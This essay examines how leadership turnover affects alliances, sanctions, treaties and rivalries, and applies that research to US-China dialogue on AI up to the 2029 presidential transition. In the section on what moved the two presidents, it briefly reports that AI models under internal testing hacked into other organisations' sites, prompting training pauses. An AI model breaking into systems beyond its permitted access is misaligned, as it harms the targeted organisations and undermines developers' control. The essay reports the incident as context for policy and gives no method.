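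Alliances are a harder test, because leaving one usually means breaking a promise. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) examines whether frequent changes of leader make democracies unreliable allies. According to Mehrl's summary of this research, new leaders are more likely to leave alliances when their support coalition is new, especially in non-democracies.

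Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, then studied four policy areas together, using data up to 2018. They chose areas that differ in how much they divide the public, how freely a leader can act, and whether international law applies.

| Policy | What they measured | Legal force | After a new coalition took power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliances | Whether states broke them | Binding if they are treaties | More change, especially in non-democracies |
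| UN voting | Change from one year to the next | None | More change, especially in non-democracies |
| Economic sanctions | Whether states ended them | Sometimes binding, if the UN imposed them | More change, especially in non-democracies, once the United States is left out |
| Trade | Change in imports between pairs of states | Binding where a trade agreement applies | More change in democracies and non-democracies |

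The United States has to be excluded from the sanctions analysis because its sanctions stay in place so consistently under different presidents that including them hides the pattern in other countries.

### Why democracies change course less

Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracies were badly suited to foreign policy because their leaders and public opinion changed so often. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds says a century of evidence shows the opposite.

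One factor in how much policy changes is the size of the coalition each leader needs, because successive leaders with larger coalitions tend to share more supporters. If two successive leaders each drew half the population at random, half of the second leader's supporters would also have supported the first, compared with only 5% if each drew 5% of the population. Real voters don't divide at random, and in a two-party country most people who voted for one president voted against the other. But both parties need the voters in the middle, who move between them and tend to dislike abrupt changes. In the podcast interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) points out that Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy, which she attributes partly to their competition for blue-collar workers.

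The other reason is that legislatures, courts and officials get in the way. The US Congress prevented Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia in his first term. A South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the plan collapsed. When Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines, he said he would move away from the United States and towards China. Mattes says this largely did not happen, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the civil service.

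Trade is the exception. Mattes notes that trade deals create clear winners and losers. Those groups know what they want from a new government and can tell whether they are getting it.

Some leaders are exceptions too. Mattes expected little change when Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as German chancellor in 2021, because his Social Democrats had belonged to her government. She attributes Germany's later decision to arm Ukraine mainly to the Russian invasion. Brandt's Social Democrats had also belonged to the previous government when he took office in 1969, yet within 14 months he had signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw that the Christian Democrats opposed.

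The pattern may also be weakening. Mattes worries that a polarised country has too few voters in the middle to pull leaders back, and that a new government may reverse a policy simply because the other side adopted it. The American record on the Paris Agreement fits this concern. The United States withdrew, rejoined and withdrew again after the White House changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Barack Obama had joined without a Senate vote, which made reversal easier. But presidents can also change UN votes alone, and democracies have voted fairly steadily there. That suggests voters in the middle did much to keep policy stable, and polarisation leaves fewer of them. Most of these reversals came after 2018, so the data do not cover them.

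### Ratification, rivalries and arms sales

*International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (Böhmelt 2019), the study most directly about treaties, finds that a change of leader makes ratification less likely. It covers multilateral treaties of the post-Cold War era. Böhmelt counted a leader as new only if the support coalition had changed, and included only cases where the predecessor had plausibly supported ratification.

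George W. Bush fits this pattern, since he abandoned the Kyoto Protocol that Bill Clinton had signed. Kevin Rudd, who ratified the same protocol on the day he replaced John Howard, would not appear in Böhmelt's comparison, because Howard had refused to ratify it. So the study shows that a new leader can end an opportunity for agreement, but it can't show how often a new leader creates one.

*Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) starts from the idea that a rivalry hurts some groups in a country and benefits others, so a different coalition may want to end it. Earlier researchers had used changes of political system, such as a dictatorship becoming a democracy, as a rough substitute for changes of coalition. Using the CHISOLS data, the study finds that a rivalry is dramatically more likely to end when the coalition behind a rival's leader changes. A change of political system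 has a separate effect as well.

This is the best statistical support for the idea that new leaders bring rapprochement. But the same conditions, such as a lost war or a bankrupt treasury, may have caused both the change of leadership and the rapprochement. A rivalry can also end without a treaty, and an event can become much more likely but still be rare. If the yearly chance that a rivalry ended rose from 2% to 6%, for example, the rivalry would still continue through that year under 94 out of 100 new coalitions.

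In his study of arms sales, Mehrl expected a change of leader to have an effect but didn't find one. After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, Russia and China kept supplying it with weapons. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had also supplied Myanmar in the previous five years, but Mehrl notes that neither a UN investigator nor SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks arms transfers, has reported them as suppliers since. He suspected that new leaders generally lose suppliers, because a supplier can't be sure what a new leader will do with the weapons.

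He tested the idea on orders of major weapons from 1950 to 2022. For each country and year, he looked only at states that had recently sold it weapons, which left 11 possible suppliers for Myanmar in 2022 instead of more than 180. He then tested whether a change of leader made a new order from those suppliers less likely, controlling for wealth, wars, alliances and lasting features of each pair of countries.

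A change of leader alone had no statistically significant effect in any of Mehrl's four main models. A change of coalition had a significant effect in only one, where it lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, which he considers negligible. He found no consistent effect in autocracies either, even those where one person held most of the power.

A government can change its UN vote or leave an alliance by itself, but an arms order requires the buyer, the manufacturer and the exporting government to agree. Mehrl points out that exporters use arms sales to gain influence, which gives them a reason to keep selling to a leader they don't yet know. Treaties between rivals also need both sides to agree, so a new leader's wish for a treaty may matter less than the UN studies suggest.

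### The turnover trap

New leaders can also make war more likely. An untested leader has good reason to seem tougher than he is, since a reputation for firmness will help him in later disputes. Rivals know this and may press him to find out how tough he is. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes how such testing can escalate crises. Political scientists call this problem the *turnover trap*.

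*Same as the Old Boss?* (2021) studies strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. It argues that the trap requires real doubt about the new leader's resolve and an expectation that the two sides will keep dealing with each other. It predicts that both conditions hold for democratic leaders whose support coalition differs from their predecessor's and for autocrats who inherit their predecessor's coalition. For both groups, disputes were more likely to escalate early in the leader's tenure than later. The risk did not decline in this way for other new leaders.

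The likely explanation for the result for autocrats is that an heir expects to stay in power and so has reason to fight for a reputation, while a leader who has just overthrown someone may not last long enough to benefit from one. The result seems odd at first because an heir should be easier to predict than a usurper.

The turnover trap suggests that the first year in office is a bad time to seek concessions, at least from these leaders. Several agreements fit this pattern. John F. Kennedy, from a different party than Dwight Eisenhower, made no progress on a test ban in 1961 and signed one in his third year. Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty in his seventh year. But the study measured disputes, not agreements, and both presidents also had to wait for Moscow to change its position.

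The same uncertainty can help end a war that is already going on. Mehrl notes that other researchers have linked changes of leader to a higher chance of ending current wars. The Korean armistice, signed less than five months after Stalin's death, is an example.

### Deaths in office and failed assassinations

Leadership changes don't happen at random, which is a problem for all these studies, and controlling for wealth or war removes only some of it. Jones and Olken avoided it by studying economic growth around 57 leaders' deaths from natural causes or accidents. A convincing test of leaders' influence requires changes whose timing is similarly close to random.

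They compared a country's average growth in the five years before each death with its average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth rises and falls anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around deaths than at other times. The variance of the changes, meaning their average squared deviation from the mean, was about 31% higher around deaths. They used this difference to estimate how much leaders affect growth.

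Annual growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points (one standard deviation). The difference between two five-year averages would therefore have a variance of 2 × 6² ÷ 5 = 14.4 from chance alone. Thirty-one percent of that is about 4.5. If a successor is no more like the dead leader than anyone else, this extra variance is twice the square of the leader's effect:

√(4.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.5

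A leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual economic growth, which is a large effect. Among autocrats alone, the figure was 2.1. When Jones and Olken repeated the test with dates five years before the deaths, growth changed no more than normal, which suggests that the deaths caused the changes.

The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, because some successors did better and others did worse. From that average alone, one would have concluded that leaders don't matter. The same could happen with treaties. If some new leaders make agreements more likely and others make them less likely, the average change might be close to zero even though individual leaders matter a great deal.

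In autocracies, the effect on growth depended on how much power the leader held. Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine cases without political parties and could not detect one in the 15 cases with them, but both groups are small. The sample also includes none of the four Soviet leaders who died in office after 1945, although three of them died between 1982 and 1985. Jones and Olken also looked at policy and found clear changes in inflation but no persuasive evidence of changes in trade policy.

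Whether an assassination attempt succeeds is often a matter of luck, so comparing leaders who died with leaders who survived comes close to an experiment. In March 1981 a gunman's bullet stopped about an inch from Reagan's heart. Had it killed him, George H. W. Bush might have been president when Gorbachev took power. Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* makes this comparison using attempts on the lives of world leaders from 1875 to 2004. It found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy, and that assassinations affected the intensity of small conflicts.

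Neither study examined treaties, and major treaties are so rare that either method would be hard to apply to them. If each of the 57 countries whose leaders died had a 3% chance of signing a major agreement with a rival in any year, which is a generous assumption, about five would sign one within three years of the death. By chance, the number would vary between two and nine more than 90% of the time. Even if leaders' deaths doubled the expected number to about ten, researchers could easily miss the effect.

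### From the average to a single leader

Even a reliable average is a poor guide to any one leader. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual national leaders to growth since 1950 and found that few were statistically significant. Jones and Olken's figures show why. If growth varies by 6 points from year to year, chance alone will typically move the average over an eight-year term by about 6 ÷ √8 ≈ 2.1 points, more than the 1.5 points that separate a good leader from an average one. Individual effects are even harder to estimate for arms treaties, because growth is measured every year but a leader may have only one or two serious chances to sign a treaty.

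On average, diplomats should expect policy to change more under a new ruling group in an autocracy than under a newly elected government, though not necessarily in a helpful direction. They should start from this average and revise it using evidence about the particular leader, such as past speeches, early appointments or a dropped demand.

These averages would have been a poor guide to Gorbachev's succession in the Soviet Union. When he took over in March 1985, the ruling party had not changed and he had inherited his predecessor's coalition, so the averages pointed to little change in policy and perhaps some extra danger. The same forecast would have been right for Yuri Andropov in 1982 and roughly right for Konstantin Chernenko in 1984. For Gorbachev, the better evidence was his public call in Britain, a few months before he took over, for talks on eliminating nuclear weapons.

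## What do these cases suggest for agreements on AI?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence. The two governments have no treaty on AI and have not announced negotiations for one. But American and Chinese developers make the strongest AI systems, so a limit on those systems would have little effect unless both countries accepted it.

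### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. Mark Beall, a conservative who favours a limited deal, wrote in Townhall that the meeting produced nothing. Biden did reach a narrow agreement with Xi that November in Lima, at their last meeting during his presidency. They agreed that a human being, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes.

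When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They signed nothing on safeguards, Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Officials held a first round of the dialogue during trade talks on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington that September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

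Trump did not sound ready to make a deal on AI when he received Xi on 24 September. He posted that day that "super intelligence", his new name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as Business Standard reported in *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Xi urged safeguards the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next evening, the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet again by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

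Washington also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said that week that it was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

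Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI models and create a direct channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the pledge on military decisions afterwards, in a television interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not define the "major military actions" he referred to. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military pledge.

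### Reagan, Gorbachev and Nixon

Days before the Beijing summit, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, asked Trump and Xi to follow the example of Reagan and Gorbachev, who "found a way to negotiate nuclear arms control". His *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* called for scientists to share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour, for governments to ensure that models are safe, and for the two countries to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. By that he meant an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control. Trump uses nearly the same word for AI in general, so anyone drafting such a treaty would first have to define the terms.

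The 1987 treaty shows that two governments that barely trust each other can agree to intrusive limits. But Gorbachev was a new leader willing to accept lopsided terms, while Xi has led China since 2012. The United States also had missiles in Europe to give up. Its nearest equivalent today is access to advanced computer chips, which may give it less leverage than it seems to. Bessent said China has placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. China might still make concessions for better chips, but American hawks would object much more strongly to selling them.

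The 1972 agreements are a closer match. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) describes how relations improved within a few years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis. By 1972, Leonid Brezhnev had led his party for almost eight years. Nixon's negotiators reused much of a plan from the previous administration, just as Trump's officials continued talks that Biden had begun. But satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers, and nothing comparable exists for AI models.

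The debate mostly refers to Nixon for his visit to Beijing. In *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't*, published in The Atlantic, Wright (2026) argues that Trump has Nixon's political freedom but lacks his purpose, which was to get China's help against the Soviet Union. In Wright's view, Trump gave up a policy of managed competition for a personal bond with Xi, which makes a crisis more likely. Wright worked on that policy in Biden's White House, so he is defending his own record, and his article discusses AI mainly in terms of chip sales. He also omits the pageantry of Nixon's own visit. The historian Sergey Radchenko, interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, says summits always have some pageantry, and that the image of Nixon walking down from his aircraft to greet Zhou Enlai changed how people saw the US-China relationship.

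### Did AI itself move the two presidents?

Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and the US and China agreed to start their dialogue on AI 16 months later. Talks had already begun under Biden, so there is little sign that a new leader created this opening. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, would probably have continued them if she had won in 2024. Trump's return may even have delayed them, since the September meeting was the first US–China dialogue on AI under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

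Something else must have changed, most likely AI itself. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to fears of a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked into other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training, then largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

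Trump and Xi decided in May to start a dialogue, so the July incidents cannot have influenced that decision, though they may explain why Bessent focused on an incident channel in September. The most likely influence before May was Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved unusually good at hacking that spring. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* mentions Mythos as a topic in China's debate about AI.

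Each government prefers an explanation of the AI talks that suits it. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The timing weakens this explanation, because the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue two months earlier. Bessent gave the opposite reason, saying the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* points out that cooperation on this basis will change whenever the lead does.

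The general thaw between the two countries also matters. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% in 2025, and China showed that it could do serious damage by restricting rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. Trump then reversed course, and the two countries reached a truce. Without it, there might have been no summits at which to discuss AI. AI probably reached the agenda because of its new capabilities, but the two men were meeting so often because the trade war had ended.

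The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 test ban. An AI incident that a company can fix by pausing training for a while puts much less pressure on a president.

### Is Trump a hawk?

If hawks find it easier to sell a deal with a rival, Trump's record on China may help him, but it is hard to class him as a hawk. He has criticised China for decades and started a trade war with it, and his first administration helped to build Washington's consensus that China is America's main competitor. Yet ChinaFile's *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump’s Approach to China* (2025) suggests that he may be the most prominent dissenter from that consensus. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he praised his "very special relationship" with Xi in Shenzhen, and told him that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".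 Voters have less reason to trust a president who talks like this to refuse a bad deal.

Two events in the spring of 2026 resemble a test of how reactions to talks with China on AI depend on who holds them. On 29 April Sanders held a discussion in Washington about the dangers of AI with participants including two Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Bessent criticised him for including them. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down with each other, as Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Trump agreed in Beijing to official talks on the same subject, and Wright found Republican hawks "largely silent".

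This fits the theory, but Wright thinks the hawks kept quiet because Trump had intimidated them. If so, their silence was closer to the party loyalty that helps explain Senate votes on arms treaties than to trust in his judgment. The proposals also differed, since Sanders wanted a treaty to ban a technology and Trump agreed to a conversation.

Views on an AI agreement may follow party lines less closely than votes on missiles did. When Semafor asked senators about talks with China, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said there needed to be "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he currently saw no path to one. Two senators are too few to show a pattern, but a president of either party would apparently find supporters and opponents in both parties.

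Trump also has a reputation for opposing regulation, which may matter more here. His administration opposes most regulation of AI and asked the G20 group of large economies to leave the technology alone. By the reasoning that made Nixon persuasive on China, voters would have more reason to believe the danger was real if an opponent of regulation accepted a limit on AI. This is only an inference, and an opponent this firm may never offer a limit.

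### Is Xi a dove?

Goldfien's theory pairs a hawk in a democracy with a dove in an autocracy, so it would require a Chinese leader like Gorbachev. Goldfien judges leaders by their early statements, which doesn't help with Xi because AI was hardly an issue between governments when he took power in 2012.

Xi's general record looks hawkish. Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst of Xi whom Wright quotes, says he "is not a dealmaker" and waits for years before acting suddenly. Hackers linked to the Chinese state have placed themselves inside the networks of American water and power utilities, where they could do great damage in a war. China also broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan.

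On AI, though, Xi has asked for human control and joint safeguards at each of the last two summits, while Trump resisted curbs at the first. These requests are weak evidence that Xi is the dove, because he gives up nothing by making them, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want the country in the lead to slow down. An offer that required China to give something up, such as letting foreign experts test its models, would be more convincing.

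Beijing also doesn't seem to see Trump as a hawk who can deliver on a deal. Hass (2026) observes in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* that Trump has made conciliatory gestures while his administration has kept competing, and that China has stayed on guard. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *What will be the main long-term impact of the Trump-Xi summit?*, Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador, expects the real contest over China policy to be between Trump and the Washington establishment. If he is right, the Chinese have to guess which side will prevail.

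### What makes AI harder to limit than missiles

Governments ordered and owned their missiles and could destroy them. But private companies develop the leading American AI models and sell them to the public, so a US president who agreed to a limit would have to impose it on firms with large investments at stake. China Focus argues that this is still manageable, since only about two dozen laboratories in the two countries work at the frontier, but that it will get harder as the laboratories' commercial networks grow.

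Some of these companies say they want a limit. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", meaning an agreed way for developers to slow down together, and OpenAI's chief scientist has also favoured coordination. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law, but a government could remove that problem. Some companies' support for a limit makes AI more like CFCs than missiles, since DuPont's support also made the ozone treaty easier to reach.

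AI also changes much faster than missiles do. The INF negotiations took six years, and the missiles under negotiation were much the same at the end as at the start. An AI agreement that named particular models would be out of date before anyone signed it. A limit on computing power would last longer but would also become less effective over time. Suppose a treaty capped the computation used to train a model, and developers learned each year to get the same result with a third of the computation needed the year before. After three years, a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. The cap would have to fall regularly, perhaps through a fixed schedule of reviews like the five-year cycle of the Paris Agreement.

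Counting AI models is harder still. American and Soviet inspectors could watch missiles being cut up and know that they were gone, but a trained model is a file, and destroying one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Chinese developers publish many of their models openly, and no government can recall a model that people abroad have downloaded. Chips and large data centres are easier to find, but the same chips serve ordinary customers, and Chinese organisations can rent computing power in other countries. The November pledge would be especially hard to check. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether a human would approve its next strike, and a software update could change that the next day.

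The two sides also do not know how far apart they are. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. But Anthropic warned in May, according to Fudan University's summary of its report, that Chinese laboratories could narrow the gap in models to a few months by exploiting loopholes in export controls, renting computers overseas and training on the outputs of American systems. The Soviet Union could accept a freeze more easily once it had roughly caught up. Estimates of the gap in AI are so uncertain that each side can hope another year will bring it a decisive lead, or fear that another year will leave it helpless.

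### The case for a deal and the case against

American sceptics doubt China's motives more than they doubt the danger. Wright thinks Xi wants a calm period to build up his strength before acting. The Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing* similarly argues that a friendly atmosphere eases American pressure while Xi deals with troubles at home such as youth unemployment and corruption in the army. Bessent, who runs the American side of the talks, still calls the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

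Some Chinese commentators are also sceptical, suspecting that American laboratories talk about safety as a way to control the technology, or that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear negotiations at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country. He traces this partly to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century.

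Not all the advocates are on the left. A year before the Beijing summit, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) made a case for an "AI deal" as part of Trump's legacy as a peacemaker. Beall thinks the 2024 Geneva talks failed because the United States had no leverage, and that it now has some. He favors continuing to compete with China while agreeing on guardrails against the use of AI as a weapon and against AI that escapes human control. An opinion article for the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that China's leaders want superintelligence only because they fear they need it to keep up, so an offer for both countries to stop pursuing it might appeal to them.

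Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that after the Trump administration kept two powerful AI models off the market while it assessed their risks, even a podcast host with hawkish views on China said that a treaty would "have to be on the table". He seems to reason that a country cannot hold back its own models for long if its rival does not. Similarly, each superpower accepted limits on missile defence largely because the other did.

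Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* draws the more modest lesson from the Cold War that enemies can cooperate against dangers neither wants, such as an accidental launch. That makes the incident channel a sensible place to begin. Like the test ban that left out underground explosions, it requires nothing that either side would need inspectors to confirm. But a channel that requires so little also limits nothing, so sceptics lose very little by accepting it. Serious disagreement will start with the first proposal that would slow anyone's AI development.

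### January 2029

The US constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, so the next certain leadership change comes on 20 January 2029. Its effect on these talks can only be inferred, and the earlier cases suggest it could either help or hinder them.

The approach of that date could help, as the end of Reagan's and Obama's terms did. Trump might want an agreement with his name on it, and Xi might prefer Trump's terms to those of an unknown successor. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already lists shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the thaw, and Trump's party lost heavily in the November midterm elections. After the presidential election of November 2028, Beijing would have little reason to sign anything with him, just as Moscow lost interest in Johnson once Nixon won.

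The successor's views would then matter a lot, because neither the dialogue nor the reported military pledge has the force of a treaty. A new president could drop both without asking Congress.

| President from January 2029 | What might become possible | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican who shares Trump's outlook | Steady continuation of the dialogue | Any limit on developers |
| A Republican hawk on China | A deal that other hawks would trust | The dialogue, if the hawk sees it as a concession |
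| A Democrat who wants strict limits on AI | Negotiations on a binding treaty | Senate approval, unless the president pays for it, perhaps with tighter chip controls |
| A Democrat who distrusts Beijing | Rules for American companies that a later agreement could build on | Progress with China in the first years |

The third row is plausible. In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and direct the government to seek international agreements against it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A president who agreed with them would still face the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties and the risks of seeking concessions in the first year in office.

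Officials can prepare for any of these outcomes, as Johnson's officials unintentionally did for Nixon. For AI, they could agree on the definition of an incident, develop shared tests for dangerous abilities and work out a method of checking large data centres. They can do this before a president wants a treaty, and a new president could use the work within months.

No date is set for China's next change of leader. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, will be 75 in January 2029, and has no obvious successor. Because he holds so much power, his departure could change China's policy on AI more than an American election would, though nobody can say in which direction.
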